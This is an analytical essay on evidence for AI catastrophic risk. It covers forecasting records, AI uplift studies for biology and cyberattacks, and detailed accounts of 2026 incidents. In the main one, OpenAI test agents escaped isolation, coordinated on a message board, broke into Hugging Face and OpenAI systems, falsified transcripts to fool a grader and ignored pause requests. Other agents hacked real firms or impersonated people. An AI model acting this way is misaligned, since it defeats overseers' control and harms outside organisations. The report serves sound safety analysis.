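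The older tournament shows the same pattern. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament's organisers scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that have known answers. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the eventual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts had given them 24.6 per cent. Both groups expected far more progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air than there was, so neither was pessimistic about technology in general.

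The LEAP table allows a rough check on how much rapid progress would raise the forecasts of catastrophe, because it separates the risk from the speed of progress. If the experts were wrong only about speed, and rapid progress were certain, their own estimates would rise from 2 to 5 per cent for 2050 and from 5 to 10 per cent for 2100. Those are large increases, but the estimates would remain well below those of insiders who fear that catastrophe is likely. The rapid scenario is also demanding because it includes physical tasks, and a proof in mathematics is weak evidence of progress in robotics.

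This check doesn't test the other half of the forecast, which is how dangerous very capable AI would be. The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The superforecasters' poor record on benchmarks is therefore a reason to trust their benchmark forecasts less, but only a weak reason to prefer the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk.

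Some of the record points the other way. As Todd notes, most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. AI capabilities arrived years earlier than forecast while the wider economy changed little, which is roughly what one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. AI has also passed many milestones early without causing mass deaths. That is mild evidence against the view that those abilities would be catastrophic in themselves, but it is not evidence about abilities that AI does not yet have.

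Forecasts of catastrophe will stay much harder to score than forecasts of test results. Suppose one person gives a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030, another gives 0.3 per cent, and no catastrophe occurs. The first person gave that outcome a probability of 95 per cent and the second gave it 99.7 per cent, so the result favours the second by a ratio of only 1.05 to 1. Todd could find the errors in the capability forecasts because they covered many questions that were answered within months, whereas catastrophe is a single question, and a clear answer would come too late to be useful.

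Predictions about smaller harms are easier to check. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The LEAP experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute predict $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Comparing these predictions with actual losses will test whether experts who underestimated what AI can do have also underestimated the harm people do with it, though it won't establish the probability of extinction.

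## Misuse: biological weapons and cyberattacks

Somebody who wants to cause mass harm usually lacks the skill, time or money to do it. AI can supply some of what is missing by explaining an unfamiliar subject, correcting a beginner's mistakes, or writing code in an afternoon that would have taken a small team weeks. More people can then attempt serious attacks, and each attempt may be more likely to succeed. Misuse can lead to catastrophe whatever goals AI systems have, because the model only has to do what its user asks.

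Researchers call such help uplift, meaning how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they already had, such as libraries, search engines and criminal forums. An attacker who would have succeeded with those tools alone gains nothing from AI except perhaps speed.

### Many attempts, each with a small chance

Suppose N people each make one attempt, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

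1 − (1 − p)^N.

The numbers in the table are invented and describe no real kind of attack.

| Invented case | Attempts | Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 200 | 0.1% | 18% |
| AI improves each attempt | 200 | 0.3% | 45% |
| AI also doubles the number of attempts | 400 | 0.3% | 70% |
| AI improves each attempt, but hardly anyone tries | 2 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

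An individual attacker would barely notice the improvement, since 997 attempts in 1,000 still fail, but the chance that at least one attacker succeeds has more than doubled. An experiment would probably not detect the improvement. If 77 people without AI each had a 0.1 per cent chance of success and 77 people with AI each had a 0.3 per cent chance, there would be a 73 per cent chance that nobody in either group succeeded.

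The last row shows how much the result depends on the number of attempts. Terrorists have seldom tried to use biological weapons, so even a large increase in their chance of success might leave the total risk small, although a single success could be terrible. Criminals attack computers constantly, so the formula gives a result close to 100 per cent with or without AI, and it is more useful to ask how much damage the worst successful attack does.

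Attempts, like safeguards, also tend to fail or succeed together rather than independently. Everyone who asks the same model may get the same wrong answer, and everyone who relies on the same software flaw can no longer use it once the maker fixes it.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The largest experiment on AI uplift in laboratory biology took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the non-profit Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology switched off.

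The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, with no teacher or written procedure. Three of the tasks together modelled the core of rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain the difference.

AI seems to have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, which they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times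 as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. In the invented example above, making success 1.4 times as likely would raise the chance of at least one success from 18 to 24 per cent.

The main comparison had little statistical power because so few participants finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, though it is stronger evidence that mid-2025 models did not make beginners competent virologists.

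The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants received a fully equipped laboratory and all their materials, and they did the tasks separately without joining them into one process. But they may have got less help from the models than a determined attacker would. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

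That preference suggests that the results were poor because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up by doing and watching. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a very small study by Los Alamos National Laboratory, had already tested this idea with employees who had never worked at a laboratory bench. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, better models will not remove it quickly.

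Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer a less comforting explanation. With colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND, they went through the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on choosing which materials to combine, a step that needs only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed this step, but many of them had ordered several wrong materials along with the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

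On the original count, 12 out of 56 people (about 21 per cent) managed the hands-on part, compared with 12 out of 29 (41 per cent) on the new count. Those 29 may have been the more able participants, so the higher figure could overstate the success rate for the whole group. But bad advice from the models explains some of the failures that people had put down to poor manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Repeating the trial with those models would show how much of a barrier the hands-on work still is.

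### Biology on a screen

The results are very different for tasks that require no lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four sets that had an expert comparison, novices with AI also beat experts without it, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

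The study was small, with 57 participants. It used models from the same period as the Active Site trial, so the difference between a fourfold gain and no clear gain probably has more to do with the tasks than with the models. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

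Earlier research had found even less uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over the internet, too small to distinguish from chance. In a RAND exercise it also describes, teams planned attacks with and without AI and produced about equally viable plans. The models tested are long out of date. Together, the studies suggest that AI first removed the barriers of knowledge and planning, and that the physical barriers have held up better so far.

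Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help beginners with laboratory work, although they had underestimated its progress on benchmarks for years. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the Active Site results. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the three core tasks, about five times the true figure. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate.

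Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent after the forecasters learned the results. When asked to imagine a new trial in which AI made success five times as likely, they put the risk at 0.7 per cent.

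A fivefold gain in skill thus slightly more than doubled their estimate of the risk. That would make sense if about a third of the original risk depended on what novices can do in a laboratory, and the rest came from accidents and people who already have the skill. Multiplying that third by five and leaving the rest unchanged would make the total risk 2.33 times as large, raising it from 0.3 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

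### Safeguards before proof

Companies have strengthened safeguards without waiting for a trial to show a large effect. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 records that the company released the model with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers took similar steps in 2025. The developers' evidence showed that the models no longer knew less than experts, which had been the reason for thinking them safe, but it did not establish that the models were dangerous.

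In an article for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, one of the senior researchers on the Active Site trial defends building safeguards before a trial has found a serious effect. A team of four needed more than a year and $1.9 million to prepare and run the study, and four new frontier models came out during it. Filters that block dangerous requests also take months to build. If developers started building them only after a trial had found a serious effect, the dangerous model would already be in use. The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release.

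This seems right for safeguards that a company can loosen if they turn out to be unnecessary. But "we could not rule it out" is a very low standard of evidence, since no test can rule out every kind of help. Filters also sometimes refuse ordinary scientific questions, and most people who ask those are trying to cure diseases.

By September 2026 Anthropic was treating its model Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training obtain and use known biological or chemical weapons, though it acknowledged that this was hard to determine with full confidence. The company judged the risk of catastrophe with safeguards in place to be low but not negligible.

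### Experts and state laboratories

Trials with beginners may be testing the wrong group, because a trained biologist may need help with only one or two steps, while a novice has to learn everything. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that an earlier model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

The results of the company's tests with experts are more mixed. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had specialists work through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. One chemist gave it 0, and nobody rated its help as highly as a world-leading expert's. The model tended to be too optimistic, and some of its figures were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge it caught such errors, while others carried them into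 their plans. This weakness is therefore less of an obstacle for experts than for novices, including experts who intend serious harm.

AI agents may help both groups. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that agents can increasingly operate specialised biological design software on their own. People without the training to run that software may gain some use of it, and experts can try out far more designs. The designs still have to be physically made and tested, though some laboratories are automating parts of that work too.

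In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presented five cases in which working scientists had used Claude for biology that could serve either medicine or weapons. The scientists, some of them on state-funded programmes, had disguised their location to get round Anthropic's ban on users from certain countries.

In one case, an outside platform was selling virologists covert access to Claude. Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible, and the company later banned the accounts. The operators returned within days and changed their platform to send questions Claude would refuse to another company's more permissive model. In another case, the filters limited a bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. A third user had a newer model draft a complete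 grant application in about an hour, and no filter stopped it, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm or present the cases as evidence of an imminent attack. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes a stronger reaction from Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the report before its release and called the examples "chilling". The facts are consistent with ordinary research by people whose governments Anthropic distrusts. They are also consistent with the early stage of a weapons programme, since the people running such programmes have often told their scientists that the work was defensive.

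The cases show that skilled people with laboratories want access to these models badly enough to cheat for it. How much the models helped is unknown, because nobody ran a comparison group and Anthropic could see only what passed through its own systems.

### Cyberattacks with AI agents

There is already direct evidence of AI misuse in cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it suspected of working for a state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with AI agents carrying out much of the operation on their own. Anthropic found that within a year this use of AI agents had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from intelligence services to lone individuals.

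Several of its 2026 cases would once have needed a skilled team:

- A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, chiefly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents checked whether security products could detect its malicious software and rebuilt the software until they could not.
- A criminal linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.
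- A single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month, paying nothing for AI because the access keys were stolen, and copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.
- A Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, and failed.

A wider sample also suggests that skill matters less than it did. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most dangerous users were distinguished by how well they organised AI agents to work through an attack, and their technical ability was a poor guide to how dangerous they were.

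These are the most notable cases from Anthropic's own files, and the company says they are not typical. It also has a commercial interest, because it sells both the models and the protection. But the victims, the stolen data and the ransom demands are real, which makes this much firmer evidence of harm than anything in biology. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, Anthropic found none of this misuse on its most capable models. Either the stronger safeguards on those models work, or Anthropic has not caught the attackers who got past them.

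### More flaws, few of them exploited

Attackers often get into a computer system through a vulnerability, a software flaw that lets someone do what the software's makers never intended. Security organisations record publicly known flaws in a shared catalogue, and AI has made such flaws much easier to find. In July 2026, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* projected roughly 66,000 new entries for the year, more than 46 per cent above the original forecast. But by mid-November the number had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* on the French technology site Clubic.

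Exploitation has not kept pace with the number of software flaws being recorded. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) by VulnCheck, a security company that tracks real attacks, counts 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 per cent of the number recorded in that period. The share was 1.9 per cent a year earlier and was still near 1.4 per cent in November. The Next Web puts its peak at 2.7 per cent, in late 2023. Flaws found with AI were no more likely to be exploited than others, since attackers had exploited only 14 of the 1,061 that VulnCheck could identify, or 1.3 per cent.

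The percentage of flaws that attackers exploit offers limited reassurance, because the number exploited can grow when the percentage doesn't, and even 1.4 per cent of 100,000 flaws is 1,400. In half a year, the number of recorded flaws rose by 45 per cent and the number exploited rose by 10 per cent. If the November share covers the whole year to that point, attackers began exploiting about 900 flaws between July and mid-November, compared with 495 in the six months before.

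The speed at which attackers exploit new flaws is a better reason for calm, at least for the first half of the year. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025. If AI were letting criminals build a working attack for every new flaw overnight, that number should have risen sharply.

Attackers may never have lacked software flaws to exploit. Anthropic thinks AI matters more for what attackers do after they break in than for giving them new ways in, because it lets them search a victim's network, understand unfamiliar systems and remove data much faster. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen passwords or access keys, which catalogues of flaws don't include. VulnCheck also counts flaws rather than victims, so the harm could grow considerably while its figures stayed flat.

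### PHP and Binance

A single flaw in widely used software can matter more than thousands of others. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, issued emergency repairs for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them while checking the code with models from OpenAI and Google. News of the flaws got out early, and according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before the sites were repaired. Five days later, according to SC Media UK, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation.

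The assumption of independent attempts fails for events like this, because an attack that worked on one PHP site would have worked on a great many others until their owners installed the fix. Here, AI helped the defence first. The flaws were in the code before any AI looked at it, and someone malicious might have found them. The episode ended well, but one good outcome is weak evidence about the odds, and website owners had only a few days' margin.

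In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported. Binance's investigation, described by Futurism, found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element, and that the attackers could have carried out every other step without AI.

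The loss is more than six times California's monetary threshold, but SB 53 counts it as a catastrophe only if a frontier model played a material part. If Segal is right, this was a conventional theft that happened to go through an AI tool, and it is better evidence of how companies connect AI to valuable systems than of what AI adds to a thief's abilities. If the hijacked tool did work that the thieves could not have done, the theft is the closest case so far to an AI-enabled catastrophe in the legal sense. Either way, nobody died, and the loss is far below the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds.

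### From these incidents to mass harm

The evidence on biological weapons includes careful experiments but almost no field data. There is a lot of field data on cyberattacks, but it includes no mass deaths, and there are very few experiments with a comparison group. Supporting a claim about mass harm would therefore require different further evidence in each field.

To establish the biological risk, somebody would have to show that AI makes a person who would otherwise have failed more likely to complete the whole sequence, from obtaining materials to releasing an agent that spreads or kills. Researchers can ethically test only harmless substitutes for parts of that sequence, so the case will always rest on inference. It would be much stronger if a new trial with 2026 models found a large effect on laboratory work, or if police uncovered a plot in which AI had solved a problem that the plotters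 could not. The case also needs some estimate of how many people would try. In the table of invented numbers, reducing the attempts from 400 to two lowered the risk from 70 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

A crude attack with a known agent could reach California's threshold without starting a pandemic. The existing evidence makes it plausible that AI helps people plan such an attack, but it gives little support to the idea that AI lets an untrained person create something on the scale of COVID-19.

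Evidence of catastrophic risk from cyberattacks would have to show that attackers can use AI to reach systems on which lives depend, such as hospitals or electricity grids, and do damage that spreads faster than people can repair it. The number of incidents does not establish this, because many small thefts do not add up to one catastrophe. In one of Anthropic's cases, which points towards such a risk, criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed that they could remotely control the current in customers' electric-car chargers. Criminals seeking a ransom have reason to exaggerate, and controlling chargers is much less serious than causing a blackout. But stealing data and controlling machinery can begin with the same break-in, so a record of theft does not show that attackers are incapable of sabotage.

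Attackers may also have lacked a motive to cause a catastrophe. Most criminals want money, and killing hospital patients would draw more police attention without earning them more. The absence of a cyber catastrophe so far is therefore partly evidence about what attackers want. It would be less reassuring in a war, or if AI agents attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack.

### When defenders use AI too

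Defenders have access to much the same technology, so an increase in attackers' abilities does not translate directly into more harm. Suppose AI multiplies the number of attempts by g and the chance of success per attempt by a, while better defences stop a fraction d of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The expected number of successes then changes by a factor of

g × a × (1 − d).

If AI doubles both the number of attempts and their chance of success (these numbers are also invented), defenders have to stop three-quarters of the would-be successes to keep the number of successful attacks from rising. If they stop 90 per cent, AI has made the world safer, with 60 per cent fewer successful attacks than before.

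Defenders in cybersecurity have an advantage because they can examine their own code before anyone attacks it, and one repair can protect millions of machines. But they find flaws faster than they can fix them. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws with Claude, had produced more than 23,000 findings, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that only 126 had led to published entries in the catalogue. Some findings may be false alarms or await disclosure, and developers may have repaired others quietly. Even so, people still have to check each report, write a repair and persuade owners to install it, and AI has sped up this work far less than the search. Attackers can exploit a flaw until the repair is installed. The Russian group's self-repairing malicious software makes defence harder still, because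 learning to recognise it may protect a defender for only a few hours.

Biological defence is slower still, because after a pathogen is released, defenders need tests, medicines and vaccines that have to be manufactured and administered. A filter on a model can make an attack harder, as it did for the bird flu researcher, but people can switch to a competitor's model or to one whose weights anyone can download.

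AI can speed up the first part of that work. In its September tests, Anthropic had five teams of biologists and AI specialists spend 16 hours devising ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Independent graders could not reliably tell which teams included specialists in plant disease, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. No group worked without AI for comparison, so the tests did not measure how much the model helped. But if AI can stand in for a missing specialist in plant disease, it may also be able to do so for a team that wants to destroy a crop.

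## Loss of control: AI agents acting against their instructions

Unlike misuse, loss of control does not require a person who is willing to do harm, because an AI agent can do damage while working on an innocent task. For years the evidence came mostly from theory and laboratory demonstrations. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke off from a test and attacked another company without being told to.

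### How training can reward the wrong thing

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The agent tries many ways of doing a task, an automated grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever tendencies led to high scores. The score only approximates what the developer wants, so training also strengthens other behaviour that scores well. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a famous case in which a program learning a boat-racing game collected the same targets over and over and never finished the race.

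Simple arithmetic shows when cheating pays. Suppose a passing result earns 1 and a failure earns 0, and an honest attempt passes with probability h. A cheat also passes unless the grader catches it, which happens with probability d and costs a penalty F. On average, cheating earns more than honest work if

(1 − d) − dF > h.

On an impossible task, h is 0. If a caught cheat scores 0, like any other failure, then F is also 0, and cheating has a higher expected reward than not cheating unless the grader catches every cheat. Even if the penalty is as large as the reward, cheating has the higher expected reward until the grader catches at least half of the cheats. Developers can also raise the right-hand side by rewarding an agent that stops and reports that a task is impossible. OpenAI has been training its models to stop and report in this way since the incident.

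All of this can happen without an agent wanting the reward, because training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. But capable models do write about graders in their chain of thought, the working notes a model produces before it acts. During one training run, an agent asked to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. It questioned in its notes whether this was allowed, then moved on. OpenAI found that attempts at such complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the July attack.

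Habits can also spread beyond the setting where an agent learned them. OpenAI trains some agents to divide up work and message each other, and it believes this is why other agents looked for ways to communicate when they had no permission to.

### Persistence, coordination and skill

Most reward hacks are only a nuisance. For example, an agent that looks up the answer to a programming exercise invalidates a measurement and wastes some money. The same tendency becomes dangerous in an agent that keeps trying, gets help from others and can break into computers.

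Persistence matters because software loses very little when an attempt fails. OpenAI's agents carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days during the attack, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Most of them failed (Fortune, 2026). If each action had only an independent one-in-5,000 chance of opening a way in, the probability that at least one succeeded would still be 97 per cent. A human intruder would probably have given up long before making that many attempts.

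Coordination can greatly increase each agent's chance of success. If 700 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of finding a way into a system and they work alone, about seven will get in. If the first to succeed tells the rest, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that all 700 can get in.

An agent's skill determines what it can reach when it gets stuck. A weak agent might alter a file it can already open, whereas OpenAI's agents found and combined previously unknown flaws in other companies' software. Training a more capable model on the same flawed reward may therefore make the problem worse, because the model can find more ways to cheat, including some that involve other people's computers.

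### The test and the attack

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. In each one, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the problems. Many may have no solution. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken in the intended way. OpenAI let some agents work on their problem for days.

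About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access. The agents got round both restrictions by exploiting weaknesses in the computer systems they shared. Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI, and the first comes from a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison.

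| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May | OpenAI starts a training run for an experimental model |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known note for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission; around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights on an internal OpenAI service |
| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy traffic brings that service down; OpenAI opens a security investigation, and its repairs wipe the agents' message board |
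| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts the tests, and agents set up a new board |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face login credentials exposed online |
| 11–12 July | Hundreds of agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks them out; agents turn to OpenAI's own network |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI system it cannot identify |
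| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate; agents gain administrator rights on one of its research clusters |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents and says so publicly |

The people who handled the July outage did not understand what the team in May had seen. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. It did not learn until three days later that the intruder was its own AI.

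OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found the message board. Those agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and roughly 700 joined the attack. The board mainly attracted agents that were stuck, since 93 per cent of the problems they discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved.

Wijk and colleagues report that within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any problem. But the agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. Most of their later work went into fooling that check, and they searched Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, largely for clues about how the check worked. Early reports had said the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers.

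OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check. An agent could have handed in its flag on the first day and passed, so the attack added nothing to the agents' scores. The agents were trying to satisfy a grader they had wrongly inferred from a research paper. This makes the behaviour harder to prevent, because agents may still cheat to pass a check they imagine, even if the developer has removed every loophole from the real grader.

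### How the agents behaved

The agents organised themselves without anyone designing the structure. One of them, which named itself PHASEONE[big], sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Others specialised in searching for credentials or keeping notes for the group. The agents also interfered with each other's work, ignored requests to pause and sometimes acted on false theories.

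Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group find out how the grader worked. This could require an experiment that would probably ruin the task of the agent that ran it. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets, or that had already seen a flag by cheating and expected to fail, and pressed them to volunteer. Several did. Whatever went on inside the models, they did not behave as if each was only maximising its own score.

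Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and then took part. One explained its decision with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes an agent that held back because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent took this as permission to proceed.

A few refused altogether. When one agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea, calling it manipulation of a real person, and the first complied. The agent that objected had also found the Hugging Face credentials, so its restraint was real but very uneven.

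No agent warned a human, and a scan of about 1,300 transcripts, the records of what agents wrote and did, found only three to six agents that considered it. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as small tests of a way to fool the grader. The agents seldom wrote about deceiving people, which is somewhat reassuring about their aims. But investigators rely on the same transcripts, so a method for deceiving a grader could also deceive investigators.

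### The damage

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets, and verified that the software it distributes was clean. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI adds that some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. The Decoder reports that agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

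Nobody was hurt, and Amodei calls the economic damage minimal. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a mode that only simulates the result.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and finished the analysis in hours. It says such work would usually take days.

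The intrusion into OpenAI itself may have been the more serious half of the incident, because the agents had administrator rights on a research cluster inside the organisation that is supposed to control them. Customer data and products were unaffected.

### An investigation with limits

Two of the three outside investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, the non-profit that tests AI models. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist of Redwood Research and was working under contract to METR. They published their findings on 26 August 2026, the same day as OpenAI's own report, after six days on OpenAI's premises. The original plan allowed two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice when the first sets of data were inadequate. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

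Critics objected that the company under investigation had set the scope. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week of that period. This left out the first message boards in May and most of the intrusion into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which did not include how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note a removal.

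The investigators also could not run the research model behind most of the attack. METR had argued that a proper investigation needs to reproduce the behaviour and search the training data, which could take weeks or months. Because the transcripts were too long to read, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although Sol agents had taken part in the attack. Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

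These limits weaken the account of the agents' motives more than the counts of agents and messages. The counts rest on a large set of records, and OpenAI confirmed the figure of 700 agents, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The findings are also embarrassing enough that heavy censorship seems unlikely. For the account of motives, an AI system sorted the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail. The public has only OpenAI's explanation of why the model behaved this way. Embedded evaluators, who have continuing access to a developer's systems, might answer such questions sooner.

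### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that runs such tests.

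The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned its way to the false conclusion that everything around it was staged, and its malicious software ran on 15 real computers. A newer research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic sees these cases as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. "Operational failure" is a fair description of a model acting on false beliefs, but it fits Opus 4.7 badly because that model had recognised that its targets were real.

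Meta confirmed a similar case in August. In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Irregular, which also ran that test, says the case involved no escape from isolation and no sophisticated hacking. Willison (2026) keeps a running list of such events. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, and Google says the model withdrew each time it found that the company was real. Google knew about this by July but disclosed it only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked.

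The British government's AI Security Institute got a more disturbing result in July, when it deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off their filters against hacking. In 19 of 122 attempts, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. One agent, running on Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a public software project. When somebody objected, it posed as a different person on a second account to vouch for the code. The attempt failed. The institute is unsure how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people.

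The rate was about 1 run in 23,500 in Anthropic's tests and nearly 1 in 6 in the institute's. The two rates do not measure quite the same thing, since an unsanctioned action can be much less serious than a break-in. Still, a gap that wide suggests that an agent's surroundings matter at least as much as the model.

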